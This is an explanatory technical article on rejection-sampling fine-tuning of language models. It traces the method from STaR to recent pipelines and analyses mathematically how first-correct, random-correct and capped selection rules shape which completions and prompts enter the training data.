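# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a model's own correct outputs: how selection rules such as first-correct shape the dataset

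## What is fine-tuning on a model's own correct outputs, and where did it come from?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on text it wrote itself. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, collects one or more attempts at each, and trains the model further on the attempts that pass. The method's main attraction is that it needs only questions and answers, not worked solutions. Worked solutions are expensive to write, while answer keys and test suites already exist for many math and programming problems.

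Researchers have applied this loop to language models since 2022, and developers still use it in 2026, usually as one stage among several. If the model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, a selection rule determines which of the five solutions go into the training data. This rule is easy to overlook, and papers sometimes describe it in no more than a sentence in an appendix.

### The loop on one problem

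A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token. Everything it writes in reply to one prompt, including any reasoning before the final answer, counts as one completion. Take this prompt:

> A bakery makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 31 rolls. How many are left?

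The developer starts by drawing several completions, say eight, independently from the same model. They differ because the draws are random, and a setting called temperature controls how random they are. If z_i is the score of token i and γ is the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z_i/γ) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/γ) over all tokens j. With only two candidate tokens, scoring 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. That limit is called greedy decoding, and under it all eight completions would be identical.

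A verifier then checks whether each completion is correct. Here the verifier is an answer key that lists 17. For programs it is a set of unit tests, for formal proofs it is a proof checker, and in some projects it is a second model acting as a judge. Suppose five of the eight completions end in 17. Three of them multiply 4 by 12 and subtract 31, and one adds 12 four times before subtracting. The fifth works tray by tray. The 31 rolls use up two trays and 7 rolls from the third, which leaves 5 rolls in the third tray and 12 in the fourth. The other three completions each contain a mistake, and the verifier rejects them.

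A prompt's pass rate, s, is the probability that a single completion passes, and the natural estimate here is 5/8. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k completions is correct. For one prompt with independent draws, it equals 1 − (1 − s)^k, so a problem that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@8 of about 57%. Benchmarks average pass@k over their problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In practice, evaluators estimate pass@1 from many draws. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates it as the share of correct responses, typically using between 4 and 64 per question at temperature 0.6, because greedy decoding gave repetitive and unstable results on long outputs.

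The developer then chooses which of the five correct completions to keep. The first-correct rule keeps only the one generated first. The developer could instead keep a random one, the shortest, all five, or one for each of the three methods.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the chosen text token by token. For a prompt x and a target completion y with tokens y_1 to y_T, the loss is

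L = − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

averaged over the dataset, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make it smaller. If the model gave the token "48" a probability of 0.5 at the point where the solution needs it, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it would add 0.11. Rejected completions appear nowhere in the formula. They become less likely only because probabilities sum to one, so whatever the kept text gains, other text loses.

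The developer can then stop, or repeat the process by sampling from the improved model. Each cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is called a round.

### STaR, line by line

Most later versions descend from *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). The method starts with a pretrained model M, a large set of problems with final answers, and a handful of examples (ten in most of the experiments) that also include written-out reasoning, called a rationale in the paper.

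The algorithm starts with M as the current model. In each round, the current model receives each problem with the worked examples before it. This is few-shot prompting, which gets a model to copy a format without changing its parameters. The model then writes one rationale and one answer per problem, using greedy decoding or something close to it.

The same model then gets the problem again with the correct answer marked in the prompt, and writes a justification for it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct among five choices. The model then writes that the answer must be a place that holds groceries before checkout.

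The algorithm then applies two filters. The first keeps every unaided rationale that led to the right answer. The second keeps a hinted rationale only if the unaided attempt failed and the hinted one reached the right answer. The algorithm removes the hint from the prompt, so the training example reads as if the model had found the reasoning by itself. It then fine-tunes the *original* model M on both sets, and the result becomes the current model for the next round. It restarts from M each time to guard against overfitting. Rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. By default, the first round has 40 training steps, and each later round has 20% more than the one before.

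STaR makes one unaided attempt per problem, so it never has to choose among several correct completions. A problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to training, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. Rationalization is meant to prevent this. On sums of two n-digit numbers, the model without rationalization mastered one length before making progress on the next, while with rationalization accuracy rose on many lengths at once. Accuracy on two-digit addition went from under 1% to 32% after a single round. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working.

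The answer filter works because wrong completions contribute nothing to the gradient when the goal is to maximise the expected number of correct answers. That gradient is the average, over sampled completions, of the gradient of log p(completion) multiplied by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. STaR approximates this policy gradient, the standard tool of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model samples outputs, receives scores, and shifts towards the outputs that scored well. It is only an approximation because STaR takes many gradient steps on one batch of data and decodes greedily, which Zelikman and colleagues concede may bias which rationales the model explores.

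They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, which has five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems like the one about rolls. In the table, "direct fine-tuning" means training the model to output the answer with no reasoning.

| GPT-J, method | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Training questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Training problems used |
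|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with rationales | 36.6% | about 0 | 3.1% | about 0 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 60.0% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 69.7% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 86.7% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the better figure nearly matches the 73.0% of a directly fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger. STaR also trained on fewer questions, because a problem without an accepted rationale never enters the dataset. With rationalization, it used 86.7% of the training questions, made up of 78.2% solved unaided and 8.5% solved with hints. Without rationalization, the model solved only 69.7%. So the hinted examples seem to have helped the model solve more problems unaided, as well as covering some it had failed.

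The CommonsenseQA results are the model's best development-set scores before it levelled off, so they are slightly inflated. They also depend on the training format. When the fine-tuning prompts left out the worked examples, STaR without rationalization reached only 60.9%, hardly better than direct fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the gain from rationalization is too small to mean much. It amounts to about 8 of the 1,319 test problems, the run with rationalization went on for ten more rounds, and hinted solutions made up just 0.5% of the training set. The larger difference, 10.1% against 5.8%, is more convincing, though both scores are low.

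A model's answers could improve without its reasoning improving, so Zelikman and colleagues ran a small study to check whether the reasoning had improved too. They had 20 crowdworkers rank rationales for questions that the model got right both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the few-shot one (p = 0.039).

Zelikman and colleagues also tried to get more solved problems by sampling each problem more often at a higher temperature, instead of using rationalization. Temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 consistently gave models that did worse than plain STaR. Their explanation is that random sampling produces more right answers from wrong reasoning, and that a model trained on such reasoning fails to generalise. In the arithmetic task, the written working became nonsensical and progress stopped. They also noted that ten samples take about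 ten times as long as one.

Nearly every later method samples at a higher temperature despite this finding. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, sampled at temperature 0.7 and got substantial gains from it. They dropped rationalization because in their preliminary experiments it produced many more right answers from wrong reasoning, the same fault that Zelikman and colleagues had attributed to higher-temperature sampling. The strength of the models probably explains part of this disagreement. GPT-J solved about 3% of GSM8K problems before training, and when a model can hardly do a task, a large share of its correct answers will be luck. Singh and colleagues worked with Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models. Neither paper tests that explanation, but Zelikman and colleagues do report a similar lower limit. The first round needs a model that already beats chance, and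 the older GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic.

### What came before and after

Alternating between finding good behaviour and imitating it predates its use on language models. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named the method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tried it on the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the expert, looks ahead for strong moves. A fast neural network, the apprentice, trains to imitate those moves and then guides the next search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) groups expert iteration with AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, because both train a network on the results of search. Zelikman and colleagues credit expert iteration as the inspiration for STaR, but they replaced the lookahead search with an answer key, so all the improvement has to come from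 discarding attempts that reach wrong answers.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, wanted to train LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to give more helpful and less harmful replies in conversation. Conversation has no answer key, so instead of checking answers they scored replies with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences between pairs of replies. For each prompt, RAFT samples K replies and keeps the one with the highest score. It fine-tunes the current model on the kept replies, then repeats the process until the scores level off. Because RAFT ranks replies against each other and has no minimum score, every prompt yields exactly one training example, even if all K replies are bad. The scores were also rough, as the reward model agreed with the human choice on 75% of held-out pairs.

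The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, who used it more narrowly than people do today. They sampled 100 completions per GSM8K problem at temperature 0.7, removed those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. They then added these to the human-written solutions in the training set, and did only one round. They found that accuracy rose with the number of distinct solutions.

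*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) returned to graded scores. ReST generates a dataset from the model, then fine-tunes the model on it several times, raising the minimum score for samples each time. The training data still includes human-written outputs, and each fine-tuning run continues from the previous model.

Singh and colleagues simplified this into ReST-EM. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps, which here are sampling with a filter and fine-tuning. They didn't need a rising threshold because their reward was either 1 or 0, and they left out the human solutions. They sampled 32 completions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for each in APPS, a set of programming tasks. They kept at most 10 correct completions per problem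 so that easy problems would not dominate the dataset. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the larger. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made results worse, which they attributed to overfitting on a training set of only 2,342 problems.

ReST-EM also returns to STaR's practice of retraining the original model in every round. *AdaSTaR* (2025) divides these methods into those that reset to the base model each round and those that continue training the model from the previous round. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches and found similar accuracy on APPS, but resetting did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. A model trained continuously can drift far from its starting point over successive rounds, and it seems to lose some general ability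 in the process.

All of these methods discard incorrect solutions, but *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second model. The generator still trains only on correct solutions, drawn from 16 samples per problem in each of three rounds. The second model trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, and learns to assign a higher probability to the correct one. On a new problem, the generator writes many candidate solutions and the second model picks one. On mathematics and programming benchmarks with Meta's LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models, this scored 4 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier self-training and verification methods. Much of that gain comes from choosing the best of 64 candidates, which takes far more computation per question than writing one answer, so the figure does not measure how much the generator itself improved.

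### How developers of current models use it

In the reports of 2025 and 2026, RFT is usually paired with a stage of reinforcement learning, and its purpose depends on whether it comes before or after that stage.

In the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning comes between two stages of reinforcement learning (RL). The developers first fine-tuned their base model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning and ran RL until progress levelled off. They then sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones. They checked answers with fixed rules where possible, and for some of the rest they used another DeepSeek model to judge the response against a reference answer. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. They added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other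 general tasks, trained the original base model on the combined data for two epochs (passes through the data), and ran RL again.

The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives scores from before and after the retraining. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 25.6% to 44.8% on the programming benchmark Aider-Polyglot. It fell from 28.2% to 24.9% on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. Guo and colleagues attribute the programming gain to general and software-engineering data added at the same point, so we cannot isolate the effect of the self-generated solutions from these scores.

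*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which covers a model that interprets images for agents in the physical world, follows the same plan at a similar scale. It describes RL as a good way to bring out reasoning but an inefficient way to produce a lot of it. So after the first RL stage, the developers drew four completions per query from the model and kept about a million that passed filters for correctness and quality. They then retrained from the pretrained checkpoint on these completions before starting the second RL stage.

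Other teams use RFT as a warm-up before RL. An untrained agent often issues malformed commands, and such attempts give RL a mostly noisy training signal. *T²PO* (2026) therefore runs the base model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, in the target environment and fine-tunes it for a single epoch on the runs that score above a threshold, without using an outside model or human demonstrations. The paper calls this "rejective fine-tuning", which has the same initials. *ActICL* (2026) likewise starts by fine-tuning each of its models on 4,000 of that model's own runs, with at most two per query. Each run must make only valid calls and earn the full score for its answer.

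RFT can also merge several models into one. *MintAct* (2026) used RL to train a separate specialist agent for each of four domains: phones, desktop computers, web pages and visual tools. A vision-language model then judged which of the specialists' runs had succeeded, and the developers fine-tuned a single general model on roughly 90,000 of the successful ones. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same method for a recommendation system. It argues that RL makes poor use of correct but rare solutions and that the model tends to lose them between updates, whereas a fixed dataset can preserve them. In both cases, the training text comes from models closely related to the one being trained, so calling it the model's "own outputs" is slightly inexact.

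The method is far from universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still trains specialists by fine-tuning and then RL, but combines them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and is trained to match the specialists' token probabilities. The fine-tuning data in *K2-Horizon* (2026) came mainly from two outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The developers filtered for correctness only towards the end of the run, when they trained again on the correct subset.

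*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) combines the two sources. Its models learn to predict the products of chemical reactions, first from Kimi K3's reasoning on 40,000 reactions and then from their own verified attempts, selected from eight per reaction. By the second stage, the 27-billion-parameter model was already right in 85.8% of its attempts. According to the paper, keeping every correct attempt would mostly have retrained the model on reactions it had already solved.

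*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) uses the first-correct rule in its RFT baseline. The task is to reorder a list of recommended items so that the one the user chose comes first. A frozen model generates eight responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, and a program checks them in the order they were generated and keeps the first that contains reasoning, finishes properly and puts the right item on top. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this produced 1,912 training examples from about 6,000 prompts. The other 68% of prompts had no acceptable response among the eight.

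## What dataset does the first-correct rule produce?

If the developer draws every completion independently, from the same model with the same settings, the first correct solution has the same distribution as one picked at random from all the correct ones. The first-correct rule therefore doesn't tilt the data towards obvious solutions, even though unusual ones tend to turn up later. This no longer holds when "first" means something other than sampling order, which is common in large parallel systems. The rule also affects which prompts enter the dataset.

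### Why the first correct completion is a typical one

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes completion y. The pass rate s is then the sum of p(y) over all correct completions. For the rule to keep a particular correct y from the k-th draw, the first k − 1 draws must all be wrong, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and the k-th draw must be y, which has probability p(y). Adding this up over the K draws that the budget allows gives

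P(keep y) = p(y) × [1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(K−1)] = p(y) × [1 − (1 − s)^K] / s.

The factor after p(y) is the same for every correct completion. The probability of keeping anything at all is 1 − (1 − s)^K, because the rule comes away empty only if all K draws fail. Dividing by it gives the distribution of the kept completion when there is one:

P(keep y, given that some draw was correct) = p(y) / s.

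This is the correct-only distribution, p+, which is the model's own distribution with the wrong completions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. The formula doesn't contain K, so a larger K makes a prompt more likely to get an example but doesn't change the distribution that example is drawn from.

Suppose you know that attempts 2, 5 and 6 passed but have not read them. Each is an independent draw from p+, so you can't tell from its number whether it is short, elegant or strange. Taking the first, the last or a random one therefore gives the same distribution. To change the mix, a rule has to depend on the completions themselves, for instance on their length or method.

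In the bakery problem, suppose the model multiplies and subtracts correctly with probability 3/8, uses repeated addition with probability 1/8, and works tray by tray with probability 1/8. The first-correct rule then keeps the multiplying solution 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If the tray method had a probability of 1/800 instead, the rule would keep it about once in 400 times. The dataset therefore contains correct solutions in the same proportions as the model produces them, whether the most frequent ones are good or bad.

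The correctness check can shift the average length by itself. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 responses per question from each of four reasoning models. On competition mathematics problems of medium difficulty, one 32-billion-parameter model's correct responses averaged about 10,900 tokens of reasoning and its incorrect ones about 17,300. The average over all responses was 13,300, so discarding the incorrect ones would reduce their average length by about 18% for these problems. On the hardest science questions in the study, however, the same model's correct responses were slightly longer. In both cases the shift comes from the correctness filter, so it is the same for first-correct and random-correct selection.

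Some researchers keep a random correct response instead of the first. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) defines conventional RFT as drawing one trace uniformly from the correct ones. In *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught models simple skills separately, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet or multiplying a letter's character code, and then used RFT on a small set of problems that combine two skills. They sampled ten responses per problem at temperature 0.9 and kept one correct response at random, so that the dataset would not fill up with samples from the few problems the model was good at. That is a good reason to keep only one response, but the first correct one would have served equally well, and on a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 it would have taken about two draws to find instead of ten.

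The "model's own distribution" here means the distribution under the sampling settings. At a temperature below 1, the kept solutions come from a sharpened version of that distribution, in which the model's most probable solutions are over-represented. This again affects both rules equally.

### Coverage and cost

Under the first-correct rule, a prompt enters the dataset with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K, which is its pass@K, where s is the model's pass rate on that prompt and K is the maximum number of samples. Each prompt contributes at most one example, so prompts with high pass rates can't dominate the dataset as they would if the developer kept every correct completion. But prompts with low pass rates are still more likely to be missing.

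Stopping at the first success also saves computation. The model makes each draw only if all earlier ones failed, so the expected number of draws is 1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(K−1). This equals [1 − (1 − s)^K] / s, the same factor that appeared in the derivation above. The following results are for three prompts of different difficulty, with a budget of eight draws.

| Pass rate | Coverage | Average draws per prompt | Average draws per kept example |
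|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 6.7 | 20 |

Together the three prompts need about 9.8 draws on average, compared with 24 if the developer always made all eight draws for each. Most of those 9.8 go to the hard prompt. The last column is the draws divided by the coverage, which simplifies to 1/s, so an example from a prompt with a 5% pass rate takes 20 draws on average, whatever the budget. A smaller budget yields fewer of these examples on average.

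If a third of the prompts had each of these pass rates, the hard third would supply about 14% of the dataset. Increasing the number of draws per prompt slowly raises the share of hard prompts included, from 34% at eight draws to 56% at 16, 81% at 32 and 96% at 64. A prompt the model cannot solve never enters the dataset, however many draws are made.

The same thing happened in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, the recommendation study that kept the first valid success of eight. Its smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, yielded examples for 1,940 of 6,000 prompts, or 32% coverage. The prompts listed between 10 and 100 candidate items, and coverage was 62% for lists of 10 and 13% for lists of 100. As a result, the longest lists made up 15% of the prompts but 6% of the training examples, while the shortest made up 10% of the prompts and 19% of the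 examples.

Coverage is also a poor measure of how good the accepted reasoning is. Putting a random item at the top would succeed at least once in eight tries on about 24% of these prompts, so the 32% may include many lucky hits. Training on the kept examples did not help. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, the smaller model went from 0.225 to 0.223, which is within the noise, and the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.237 to 0.211, which is too large a drop to be explained by the choice of test users. The first-correct rule is unlikely to be the cause, because picking a random success among the eight would have produced the same kind of dataset.

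### What a training step on this data improves

Training raises the probability of the kept completion, but the developer cares about the pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when a developer samples until a correct completion appears and takes one SFT step on it, the step follows, on average, the gradient of the logarithm of the pass rate.

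The proof takes a few lines. The gradient of log s is the gradient of s divided by s. Since s is the sum of p(y) over correct completions, and the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y),

∇ log s = Σ [p(y) / s] × ∇ log p(y), summed over correct y.

The weights p(y)/s are the probabilities under p+, so the right-hand side is the average of ∇ log p(y) over completions y drawn from p+. Each ∇ log p(y) is the ordinary SFT update for that completion, and sampling until the first success draws y from exactly p+. The update from a single completion is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average equals the right-hand side. Davis and Recht let the developer average the updates from several correct completions, which reduces the noise without changing the expected update.

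Using the logarithm of the pass rate gives hard prompts more weight. Raising a pass rate from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 0.18 to its logarithm, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only 0.011, even though both improve accuracy by the same amount.

With a limited budget, some prompts produce no correct completion and the developer skips them. The average update is then the coverage times ∇ log s, or

[1 − (1 − s)^K] / s × ∇s.

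The multiplier is once more the expected number of draws. For the three prompts in the table, an equal gain in pass rate counts 1.1, 2.0 and 6.7 times as much as it would under plain accuracy. The true logarithm would give 1.1, 2 and 20. A finite budget therefore caps the extra weight on hard prompts, and the multiplier never exceeds K. Davis and Recht give the function that such updates climb:

h_K(s) = log s + H_K + Σ (1 − s)^r / r, summed over r from K + 1 upwards,

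where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The constant H_K has no effect on training, and the last sum shrinks as the budget grows, so the function approaches the logarithm. At K = 1 it is simply s, the plain pass rate. It can also be written as pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@K/K, which may be easier to picture. Davis and Recht derived it for the case where the developer averages over all correct completions among the K, but one first-correct completion has the same average update, since each of them is a draw from p+.

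The extra weight on hard prompts isn't obviously a good thing. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm of the pass rate to the pass rate itself. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximise both, so the choice affects only the path training takes and, if the model can't answer everything correctly, which questions it does worse on. They also think the practical effect is hard to predict when there are many different questions.

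All of this holds for an update to the model that produced the samples. But RFT normally takes many steps on a fixed dataset, and after the first step the model being updated is no longer the one that produced the samples. In the reranking study, for example, training the smaller model took roughly 120 steps (two passes over 1,940 examples in batches of 32).

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a prompt has two correct solutions, A and B, and the dataset contains only A. After some training, the model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. It is now always right, so log s is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. But the SFT loss on A is still −log 0.6, or 0.51, and every further step moves probability from B to A without making the model more accurate. Training on A still raises a lower bound on the pass rate, which is always at least the probability of A, but it no longer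 follows the gradient of log s and only narrows the model's range of solutions.

### When "first" means first to finish

A model server usually generates many completions in parallel. If it starts all K together and they run at the same speed, the first correct one to finish is the shortest correct one, so the result about p+ no longer applies.

The size of the bias depends on the pass rate. Let F(L) be the share of correct completions, under p+, that are no longer than L tokens. A single draw is both correct and no longer than L with probability s × F(L). The kept completion is therefore that short with probability

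[1 − (1 − s × F(L))^K] / [1 − (1 − s)^K],

whereas under sampling order the probability would be F(L). Now set L to the median length of a correct completion, so that F(L) is one half. With eight parallel draws, the kept completion is shorter than the median 99% of the time at a pass rate of 0.9, 90% of the time at 0.5, and 54% of the time at 0.05. Easy prompts suffer most, because many correct completions compete to finish first. On a hard prompt there is usually only one, and it gets kept whatever its length.

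Hassid and colleagues found that the shortest of 20 responses to the same competition mathematics problem was between 31% and 48% shorter than a random one, depending on the model. For the 32-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, the lengths were 5,791 and 11,218 tokens. These responses had not gone through a correctness filter, so the figures don't directly describe an RFT dataset, but they suggest that selecting by finishing order can cut the length of the training text by a third or more. The shortest responses were also correct more often on average, at 60.0% against 55.5% for that model. A developer might want this bias, but would then have reason to select short solutions deliberately instead of relying on finishing order.

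Most of the published evidence on finishing order comes from RL, where many systems now train on completions as they arrive instead of waiting for the slowest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that shorter completions tend to finish first and dominate the early training batches. Its developers can discard some of these short completions to avoid overfitting to them, and they limit how many samples from each dataset run at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns of the same problem early in training and adds that the model could learn a spurious link between length and reward. Its system generates several batches' worth of completions, which gives the long ones time to finish, then sorts them by length and builds each batch with one completion from every length group.

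Finishing order can bias the choice of prompts as well as the choice of completions. In *Forge*, the Chinese company MiniMax describes how it trains agents on tasks that take anywhere from seconds to hours. Taking whichever tasks finished first filled the early data with short, easy ones, and the hard ones arrived in clusters later. MiniMax's scheduler therefore uses a sliding window, which might span 30% of the queue. It can take any finished task inside the window but none beyond it. The window moves forward only as the tasks at its front are used, so slow tasks cannot be put off indefinitely.

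Other systems start more attempts than they need and cancel the slowest. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, reports that the system cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, or nearly 9%, in one training step. The batch was still full, so the count of completed batches didn't reveal the cancellations. Shuffling the tasks before launch doesn't remove the bias against slow attempts, because the system introduces it when collecting the results.

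*RollPacker* (2025) reports a larger effect on length. In its "short rounds", the system launches 1.25 times as many prompts as it needs, with 1.25 times as many responses for each, and keeps the first to finish. This cut the longest response in a training step by a factor of up to 8.9. To avoid distorting the data, the system saves the slow prompts for occasional "long rounds" in which every response can finish, but the short rounds still discard each prompt's slowest responses.

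None of these systems builds a first-correct dataset, so their figures show only that the mechanism exists and that its effect can be large. RFT may in one respect be more exposed to it than continuous RL, where a long completion that misses one batch can often join a later one. If an RFT developer stops sampling as soon as the dataset reaches its target size, any completions still running are lost.

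A developer can easily avoid this problem by numbering the attempts at launch and keeping the correct one with the lowest number, rather than the first correct one to come back. If attempt 3 of eight passes, the server can cancel attempts 4 through 8 and wait only for 1 and 2. The reranking study avoided the problem by going through its responses in the order they were generated.

### Other ways the order can matter

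The derivation also assumes that every attempt uses the same settings. Suppose a developer makes one attempt at a low temperature, with a pass rate of 0.6, followed by seven at a high temperature, with a pass rate of 0.5 each. Under the first-correct rule, about 60% of the kept solutions come from the low-temperature attempt, compared with 15% if the developer chooses randomly among the correct ones. The datasets differ because the first-correct rule favors whichever setting is tried first.

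Giving priority to earlier attempts can be useful. STaR applies a first-correct rule across two prompts, using hinted reasoning only when unaided reasoning fails, because unaided reasoning is considered more valuable. Choosing at random between two correct attempts would let in far more hinted reasoning. Retries that show the model its earlier mistakes also have a fixed order, since the second attempt depends on the first.

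If the verifier rejects every completion that hits the token limit, as in the reranking study with its cap of 2,048 tokens, first-correct and random-correct selection still sample from the same distribution, but it includes only the correct completions that fit. Suppose the pass rate without a limit is 0.4 and half of the correct completions are too long. The effective pass rate drops to 0.2, coverage with eight draws falls from 98% to 83%, and the dataset contains none of the longer completions. It also excludes any problem that can only be solved with a completion over the limit.

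Such limits can be tight compared with what a model normally writes. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) collected training samples with a limit of about 8,000 tokens from a model that averaged 16,000 tokens per problem on a separate test suite with a much higher limit. He wanted to make the model more concise, so he deliberately excluded long samples and also kept the two shortest correct samples. A developer who sets the same limit only to save money gets part of the same effect.

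If the attempts run one after another and share a time limit, later attempts have less time than earlier ones. A long solution is therefore more likely to finish in time as the first attempt than as the eighth.

The last exception can arise over several rounds of training, if developers keep the first solution ever found for each prompt and sample again only for unsolved prompts. With eight draws per round, a prompt whose pass rate is 0.5 in the first round has a 99.6% chance of getting its permanent example from the first and weakest model. Later models may write much better solutions to that prompt, but those solutions will not enter the dataset. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 66% chance of remaining unsolved after the first round, so the newer models mainly supply examples for hard prompts. STaR avoids this by collecting a new dataset in each round.

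Discarding old samples can introduce its own bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) examines RL systems that reject a sample if the model has been updated too many times since it began writing it. In a test with a fixed model, prompts that the model answered less accurately tended to have older samples, probably because answers to hard problems take longer to write. A strict age limit therefore tends to remove hard prompts. The system with such a limit earned higher rewards late in training than one that waited for every sample, but this may only be because it was training on easier problems.

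### Has anyone tested first-correct against random-correct?

No published experiment seems to compare the two rules with everything else held fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models after pretraining, treats keeping one completion per prompt as a design choice to settle by experiment, and notes that many details of rejection sampling are poorly documented.

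The closest evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment by Hassid and colleagues. They generated ten responses to each of 1,000 questions, then trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest response to each question and another on a random one. The version trained on the shortest responses scored 57.9% on competition mathematics, against 56.3% for the random version, and used 5.8% fewer tokens. The 1.6-point gain is modest for a test of 90 problems. The responses also came from a model other than the one being trained and had not been filtered for correctness, so the experiment is at most weak evidence of how finishing order might affect an RFT dataset.

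If samples are independent, both rules produce datasets with the same distribution. Any difference between two models trained on them would be due to chance, and the experimenter would need several runs of each to see that. It is more useful to test whether the samples really are independent, which requires no training. For each prompt with at least two correct completions, the test compares the length of the first correct one with the average length of the others. Over many prompts, the average difference should be close to zero. If the first ones are consistently shorter, the pipeline is probably listing completions in the order they finished.

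## How does the number of samples kept per prompt change what the model learns from?

The selection rule also determines how much each prompt counts in training. If a developer keeps every correct completion, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time supplies eighteen times as many examples as one that it solves 5% of the time. Keeping one completion per prompt narrows that gap, mainly by discarding examples from easy prompts. Under either rule, a prompt that the model never solves supplies no examples.

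### Weights under keep-all, keep-one and a cap

Suppose the developer draws K independent completions for a prompt with pass rate s, and N of them turn out to be correct. On average N is K × s, so that is the prompt's weight when the developer keeps everything. When the developer keeps one, the weight is the coverage from the previous section, 1 − (1 − s)^K. A cap of m lies in between. It keeps N completions or m, whichever is smaller, and the average number kept is

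P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + … + P(N ≥ m).

With m = 1 this is the keep-one rule, and with m = K it is keep-all. For the three prompts from the previous section, with eight draws each, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Average examples from prompts with s = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05 | Shares of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 7.2, 4.0, 0.40 | 62%, 34%, 3% |
| Cap of 4 | 4.0, 3.5, 0.40 | 51%, 44%, 5% |
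| Cap of 2 | 2.0, 2.0, 0.39 | 46%, 45%, 9% |
| Keep one | 1.0, 1.0, 0.34 | 43%, 43%, 14% |

The hard prompt supplies almost the same number of examples under every rule. A cap raises its share only by discarding examples from the other prompts, and the total falls from 11.6 examples to 2.3. Drawing more samples raises the hard prompt's share under keep-one but not under keep-all, where doubling K doubles every prompt's count.

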